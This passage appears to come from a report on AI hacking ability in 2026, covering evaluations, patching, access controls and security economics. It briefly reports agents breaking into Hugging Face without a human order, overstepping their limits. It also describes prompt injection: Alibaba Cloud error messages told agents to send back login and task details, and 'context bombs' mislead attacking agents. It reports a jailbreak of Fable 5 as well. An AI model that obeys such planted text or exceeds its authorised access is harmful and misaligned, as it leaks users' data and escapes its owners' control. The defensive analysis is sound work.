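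Suppose the maker of the building firm's accounting package asks a coding agent to find out why the program crashes on some invoices. The agent reads the code that opens an invoice and notices that the code reserves a fixed amount of space for the supplier's name. It guesses that a very long name overflows that space, so it tests the program on an invoice with such a name. If the program doesn't crash, the agent uses the result to make a better guess, and may go through dozens before it finds the cause.

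An attacker trying to break into computers through the accounting package would take the same steps. The crash may be a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a system's security, because text that overflows its space can sometimes change what a program does next. The two jobs differ only after the agent has found the flaw, when the maker needs a fix and the attacker needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw.

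Defenders often want the exploit too, because it proves that a flaw is real and serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in the library, since patched, and built an exploit that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

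Companies also pay for penetration tests, in which experts attack a network with its owner's permission. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys more than a dozen agents for this work. One of them, PenHeal, has one part that finds vulnerabilities and another that ranks them and proposes repairs within a budget.

Attack and defence also require some different skills. An attacker usually has to avoid detection, while a defender has to write a fix that breaks nothing else and install it on every affected computer. In 2026, writing and installing fixes was the slow part of defence.

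### Measuring hacking ability in human hours

A break-in can take dozens of steps, so besides knowing about security, an agent needs to keep track of what it has tried and recover from failures. Coding agents need these same two abilities to work for hours on a large program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that hacking ability is emerging from general gains in AI, according to gentic.news.

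AISI tracks the growth of this ability with the cyber time horizon, the length of hacking task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute estimates it:

1. Give each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
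2. Run a model on all the tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens for each.
3. Use the success rates on shorter and longer tasks to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
4. Repeat this for the most capable models at each date, and fit an exponential curve to the results.

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

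H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second.

Two models then exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, AISI also couldn't measure how long a task would have to be before these models began to fail.

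The doubling times are rough, because they depend on a small number of models and on estimates, partly guesswork, of how long the tasks take people. Still, leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The similar pace fits the idea that hacking ability comes with general ability, but it doesn't prove it, since developers may have been training their models for both. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

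AISI's token limit makes models easier to compare, but the resulting horizons underestimate what an attacker could do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular gave models much larger budgets. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which even a petty criminal could afford.

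### From undefended networks to a hardened one

Time horizons are measured on short, self-contained problems. To test whole break-ins, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit one after another. The first two were "The Last Ones", a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and "Cooling Tower". No model had completed either before 2026.

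| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges were easy targets in some respects. They were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access to the network. A success showed that a model could plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could get past a competent security team.

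Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. That is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but the results should still be taken seriously, because two companies had reached the same level within weeks of each other.

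AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. Its design follows many recommended practices and was reviewed with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Nobody planted a way in. The agents got a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of the research systems without human help.

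AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that rate would make little difference to an attacker who can afford to try again.

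The agents did more than run well-known hacking tools. AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), describes how they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. A good engineer tracks down a fault in much the same way. The institute hadn't seen agents work like this in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one of the protections built into Windows because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. AISI had also intended the agents to break into the outer machines before they could reach the protected servers, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. The developers'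 safeguards on the models were off, so a member of the public couldn't expect the same results from the models on sale.

Other differences make it hard to compare the range with a real network. Zero Energy has no cloud services, no staff who might click on a malicious link and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. Some of these would give an attacker more to exploit. AISI also thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the agents' results.

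Tests on real products show the same trend, but with less success. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to what is difficult for AI models.

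### Break-ins carried out with agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. The public evidence for this second case is much thinner.

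The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was technically more impressive than the espionage campaign, but no human attacker had ordered it. Human attackers have mostly used agents to do familiar things faster. In October, someone compromised the European Commission, reportedly with a hacking framework called Artex. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), an article for the news site The Record.

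The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. Many of the attackers use harnesses that security professionals wrote to test their clients' networks, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These harnesses work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run at scale. But they don't give attackers any new techniques, and the NCSC says none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Following its standard advice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

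Without a count of incidents, the size of the rise is unclear. The NCSC describes these attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, so the record may also be missing attacks by quieter agents.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that they hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible because the November attacks exploited weaknesses that existed before anyone had capable agents, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections to a company's systems. Attackers seem to have barely started exploiting the vulnerabilities that models are now finding in widely used software.

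### Why repair became the bottleneck

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. It gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

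Anthropic hasn't published how many of the partners' ten thousand have patches. It has done so for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can read and use and which volunteers often maintain. The figures are from 22 May 2026:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Found and rated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
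| Confirmed as real, whatever the severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nine in ten of the findings that people checked were real, a good record for any method of searching code, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same share holds for the unchecked findings, the search found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. At that point, maintainers had patched 14% of the ones they knew about, or about 2% of the estimated total.

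Anthropic gives two reasons why 75 is too low as a measure of progress. Maintainers normally get 90 days before the finder publishes a vulnerability, and most of that time hadn't yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But the company accepts that the number also reflects a real problem.

After the model finds a flaw, people do nearly all the remaining work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check that no fix exists and write a detailed report. A maintainer then has to design a fix, which takes two weeks on average for a serious bug. Maintainers already faced a flood of worthless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

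Companies repair code faster when they own it, because they don't have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. Large projects have also been patching faster since May. The maintainers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. Nobody has published a figure for how many remained, so it is unclear whether repair has caught up.

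A patch also protects people only once they install it. Attackers can read the patch to learn where the flaw was, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. So people who find flaws usually wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details.

### Planted text as a trap for agents

An attacker's agent has the same weakness as the building firm's mail agent. It reads whatever it finds on the network it is attacking, and the network's owner controls that text. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath warn that this weakness could turn a legitimate penetration-testing agent against the wrong target. Defenders can also exploit the weakness to waste an intruder's time.

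Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching intruders, calls such traps context bombs. Its first ones were short texts meant to trigger a model's safety rules so that it would refuse to continue. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, published in October 2026, tested nine more elaborate traps on seven models. Each agent started with limited access to a cloud account that contained real vulnerabilities, and had two hours to steal data, run code or gain more access.

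Some of the traps gave the agent a long, pointless task, such as decrypting worthless files or waiting on a slow service. One model, GLM 5.3, wrote during one of these tasks, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." Another trap was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and stopped early, leaving vulnerable systems alone.

Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the traps cut attackers' success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra ran for almost nine times as long and achieved less than half as much. But the fake report alone seems to have helped Astra, which reached its first goal sooner with it than without it.

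A vendor ran these tests on its own idea, and the two-hour limit makes the traps look more effective, because an agent that loses enough time fails, whereas a real attacker could leave it running. If costs rose by the same factor in Zero Energy, which is a different test, the median run would go from $168 to about $3,900. That would make it too expensive for a criminal to attack thousands of small firms, but it wouldn't stop a government.

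Attackers will probably adapt too. Researchers who studied a particular defence against prompt injection usually got past it, and an attacker who has read about fake security reports can tell an agent to distrust them. Still, the defender has an advantage that the building firm's owner lacks, because a trap that fails does little harm and one that only delays an intruder gives the security team more time to respond.

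Planted text can also come from a supplier. In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage their rented servers, was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents to send back the computer's login name, its internet address, the location of the project's code, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) notes that the developer's queries needed none of this information.

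Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages. It said that an agent's rapid requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would no longer write such measures as prompts. This doesn't fully explain the messages, because the developer could trigger one with a single request. One other user couldn't reproduce the message, and there is no evidence that any agent handed over the information.

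The incident may therefore have done no harm, but it shows a gap in the usual precautions. Under the Rule of Two, owners should be careful with input that an attacker could have influenced, and few people would have put an error message from their own cloud provider in that category. The developer confirmed that the message came from Alibaba Cloud's servers, but this did not establish whether an agent should obey it.

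### Who gains in the long run

People who expect attackers to keep the advantage often point to cost. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for their whole attack surface, while attackers can still afford it for the part they target. If checking one system costs $168, a company with a thousand systems must spend $168,000 to check them all, while an attacker may need to check only one. On this view, fast patching doesn't help much, because the company can't patch flaws it couldn't afford to look for.

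The argument is weaker for software that many people share. Mozilla has to search Firefox only once to protect everyone who installs the update, so the cost per user is tiny. The argument is stronger for mistakes that each company makes on its own network, such as a forgotten key or a badly configured router. No software maker can fix those for its customers, and the NCSC found attackers exploiting such weaknesses this autumn.

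Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has a different reason to expect attackers to gain more, at least in the short term. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. As Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender who lets an agent change live systems may lose a database, as PocketOS did. The argument depends on patching and other repairs continuing to wait for human approval while attacks speed up. It would be much weaker if defensive agents became reliable enough to work alone.

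Anthropic expects defenders to win eventually. It describes a future in which developers use models like Mythos Preview to catch bugs before release, important code is much more secure, and hacking is much rarer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells the models, but its reasoning is sound for new code, which defenders can search and fix before anyone else sees it. For older software, the forecast depends on people writing and installing patches faster than attackers can exploit the flaws.

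It also assumes that the supply of flaws runs low. Firefox gives reason to doubt this, because after Mozilla had searched it with one Claude model, a newer one found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities two versions later. Next year's models may likewise find flaws in code where this year's find none. Defenders would then have to search again with each new model before attackers get it. They could still gain an advantage if each search leaves fewer serious flaws than the last, but nobody has yet shown this by running several successive models on the same program.

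An intermediate view between these forecasts is that the danger is greatest now, while models find flaws quickly and people fix them slowly. Anthropic takes this view of the near future, though it is optimistic about the long run. Horne shares this concern about the near future. According to Martin, he warned in November that Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months, because attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. This period will end only if patching catches up, which depends less on companies like Mozilla than on the users who are slowest to update their software.

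So far, the evidence from 2026 best fits the view that there will be a dangerous transition. Software makers have issued patches at record rates, AI-assisted attacks increased within months of this, and attackers are still using old weaknesses. This evidence can't settle whether attackers or defenders will gain in the long run, because all three views predict roughly the same events for the first year.

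After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that their risks had changed. The centre wants IT teams to install patches within hours and to put fewer systems on the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many small firms won't be able to patch that quickly, and a rushed update can break something. Taking a system off the internet is often easier, and it protects against remote attacks even through flaws that nobody has found yet.

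## Limiting who can use the strongest hacking abilities

Patching takes time, and developers can give defenders some of it by controlling who uses a new model. A company whose model can both find and exploit flaws has four main choices, which it can combine:

| Choice | How it should work | Whom it stops | Whom it inconveniences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay release | Nobody outside the company uses the model until the safeguards are ready | All outside attackers, until a rival releases an equal model | Every customer, including defenders |
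| Admit selected defenders | Organisations that look after important software get the model early and fix flaws first | Attackers who can't pass the checks or get hold of an approved account | Defenders who aren't on the list |
| Release with misuse filters | Anyone can use the model, but a classifier blocks harmful requests or answers | Attackers who can't get round the filter | Honest users whose work looks like hacking |
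| Remove the ability in training | The model never learns to hack well, so it needs less guarding | In principle everyone, including people who download the model | Defenders who want a model that can find and test flaws |

Anthropic has used the first three since April 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried the fourth in October.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it off general sale. More than 40 organisations could initially use it through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

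Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with misuse filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Commercial pressure may have been one reason for the speed. Anthropic attributes it to moving staff from other teams and doubling the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

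Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 on the same day. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), which offers one model under two names at the same price. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. When Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers it. Anthropic also stores Fable users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, though some customers can opt out. This storage may put off firms with confidential code.

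Anthropic now has to limit access to hacking abilities in more than its top model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off on CyScenarioBench, Anthropic's own hacking test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Security teams can apply for fewer restrictions on Opus 5.5 too.

### What the filters block

Anthropic's filters are smaller AI systems that check both requests and the model's answers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, because a program's maker and an attacker might word it the same way.

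The filters also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets only slightly past the filter reaches material that wasn't dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that this would frustrate honest users.

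Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone three days after the launch. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

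Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same work. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

These results support a common objection to restricted access, that cheaper models find similar flaws anyway. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set a Mythos-level model apart. This is a good defence of the filter's record, but it also implies that blocking such work in Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker, who can use another model.

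The case for filters is stronger for the hardest work, where cheaper models still fall short. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The test measured how far each model got towards a working exploit for 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and K3 scored 32%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 never managed to run its own code freely, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 of the 41.

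After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the technique had given attackers nothing new, and that it will keep working to reduce the filter's false alarms. It directs security teams to its verification programme, which loosens the restrictions for approved organisations. The programme helps security companies more than programmers who only occasionally work on something that looks like hacking.

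The filters seem hard to defeat. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested them and found them extraordinarily strong, and by the end of June nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic says in its system card that breaking them is extremely difficult but not impossible.

Even so, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Stronger models need better filters because an attacker who gets past them gains more. The pause has pushed back some launches and is separate from the six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. It binds only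 Anthropic, so attackers and defenders may get comparable abilities from a rival in the meantime.

### Approved users

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement from the opposite direction. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters about two weeks after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, then loosened the filters for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

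| Level | Who gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Defenders who pass OpenAI's vetting | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | At first, defenders of critical infrastructure, after stricter checks | Specialised work such as penetration tests |

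OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* puts it roughly level with Mythos on tests of attacking ability. The public could therefore use GPT-5.5, a model of about the same strength, with filters, within weeks of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos.

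Identity checks confirm who someone is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular network. OpenAI partly addresses this by still blocking its vetted defenders from some activities, such as stealing passwords and exploiting other people's systems. A penetration tester may need to do both with the client's consent, which is why the more permissive level exists.

Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts, because they already buy illegally resold access to ordinary ones. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a phishing-resistant login.

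Some people object that approved access favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They also included security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which gained an advantage over smaller competitors. Constellation Research considers the project both a good approach and great marketing for Claude.

Anthropic has responded by widening access in stages. It expanded Glasswing in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced an additional $35 million in credits for open-source security and plans to let more organisations apply for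 Mythos. OpenAI also expects to broaden access as its checks improve.

The August announcement also offers Mythos 5 inside security products. A customer can have the model scan code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask it for an exploit. This suits small companies, most of which would rather buy a repair than run a hacking model. The maker of the building firm's accounting package could use such a product, and the firm would benefit without applying for anything.

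It helps independent researchers less, because they often need the exploit itself as proof. Anthropic also first offered its own scanner to customers on its Enterprise plan, and the scanner checks only code the customer owns.

### Taking hacking out of the training

Filters and approved accounts work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without either, so its developer has to limit the model's hacking ability before release.

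Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
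| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The score rose by 47.7 percentage points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.2 without the cuts, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain. On a coding test, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

The obvious explanation is that most of the new hacking ability came with better coding, since the two share many skills. But the result doesn't prove that hacking and coding are inseparable. Moonshot may have missed some of the material it meant to remove, and because it built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, the new model may have kept what K3 had already learned. It is also unclear whether the removal made the model worse at legitimate work, because there is no coding score for the version trained with nothing removed.

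K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits, which is some evidence that a model can be generally capable without being good at hacking. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. If K3 did learn from Fable, its training data would have included plenty of good code but few exploits, because Fable's filters block those. The accusation is unproven, and within months K3's successor closed much of whatever gap K3 had between coding and hacking.

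Attackers can also switch to another model if one developer removes hacking abilities from its own. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the released K3.1 Pro. And anyone with enough computing power can train a downloaded model on the missing material.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a strong model helps defenders only until attackers can get a similar one without restrictions. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay by matching open-weight models with older closed models that performed about as well. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. It matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on a simulated company network. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months,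 down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

AISI is more confident in the comparison on short tasks, because it had 70 of those and only a few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI had estimated that the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that far behind could handle tasks about one-third to one-half as long.

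If the lag held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and open-weight developers might take longer to match it. K3's weak exploit scores suggest that they needed more than four months. K3.1 Pro may have caught up with Mythos Preview, but Moonshot's in-house test isn't enough to tell. The company says only that the model remains behind the best closed models, which have improved since April.

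A head start of 4 to 7 months is short compared with the time repairs take. The usual 90 days for a fix and 45 more for users to install it add up to about four and a half months, and that period starts only when somebody reports the flaw. The head start may be enough for Mozilla, but perhaps not for volunteers with a long queue of reports.

Once open-weight models have the ability, it may also be cheap to use. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. The safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered the tests. A developer that discovers a serious problem in a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

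## How money is spent on agent security, and why

Attackers will probably soon get models much like the restricted ones, so a company that runs agents has to pay for some protection of its own. Economists and security researchers studied how much to spend on security long before AI agents existed, and their work also suggests which kinds of protection companies will fail to buy.

### How much protection is worth buying

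In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors at the University of Maryland, published a widely used model of how much an organisation should spend on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the model for managers.

The model starts with something worth protecting, such as a customer database. The chance of a breach is v and a breach would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends an amount z on security, the chance of a breach falls to S(z, v). The firm should choose the z that makes this expression as large as possible:

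[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The term in square brackets is the reduction in the chance of a breach. Multiplying it by L gives the expected loss avoided, and subtracting z leaves the net benefit. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, the best amount to spend on security is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

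A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same small fraction, a, of the remaining risk, so that S(z, v) = v·e^(−az). Let x be a·vL, which is roughly the loss that the very first dollar prevents. The next dollar stops paying for itself when x·e^(−az) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by the expected loss gives

z / vL = ln(x) / x

If the first dollar spent on security prevents a dollar of loss or less, the firm should spend nothing. If it prevents hundreds of dollars of loss, a small budget removes most of the risk. Spending is highest relative to the expected loss when the first dollar prevents e dollars of loss (about $2.72). The firm then spends 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

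The most exposed asset doesn't always deserve the largest security budget. The 2016 paper illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer that has several databases. One would cost $100 million if breached and has a 20% chance of a breach, so the expected loss is $20 million. The paper assumes that the first million dollars of spending halves that loss. The second million saves another $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth $1 million, so the firm stops at $4 million. Another database of the same value has an 80% chance of a breach but gets only $3 million, because the paper assumes that spending reduces risk faster where the weaknesses are worst.

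The 37% limit assumes that security spending has diminishing returns and can bring the chance of a breach close to zero but never to zero. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two broad families of S, and mathematicians later extended it to many more. Other researchers found cases where the limit fails. For example, if a control has a single fixed price and removes the whole risk, it is worth buying at any price below the full expected loss. Some controls on agents come close to this, such as disconnecting the payment tool, which ends one kind of theft in exchange for a fixed loss of convenience.

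The model also assumes that v and L are known, and it is based only on average losses, although a small firm may care a lot about avoiding one ruinous month. It assumes that S is stable too, but attackers study defences. Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the published defences they tested, so a firm that had set its budget using those defences' original results would have bought much less protection than it thought. For agents, the 37% figure is more useful as a warning against overspending than as a way to set a budget.

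### When other people bear the loss

Gordon and Loeb's original model includes only the losses of the firm that does the spending. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security tends to fail when the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers if it fails.

Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Liability can therefore affect both how much a company spends on security and what it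 buys.

Anderson also reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals using those machines to attack Amazon.

Agents create the same problem. The owner decides what an agent can reach and who checks its work, but a hijacked mail agent may leak the details of the owner's customers. Agents can also harm strangers, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

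An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company's purchasing agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss. The expected loss is

10,000 × (1 / 100,000) × $20,000 = $2,000 a month

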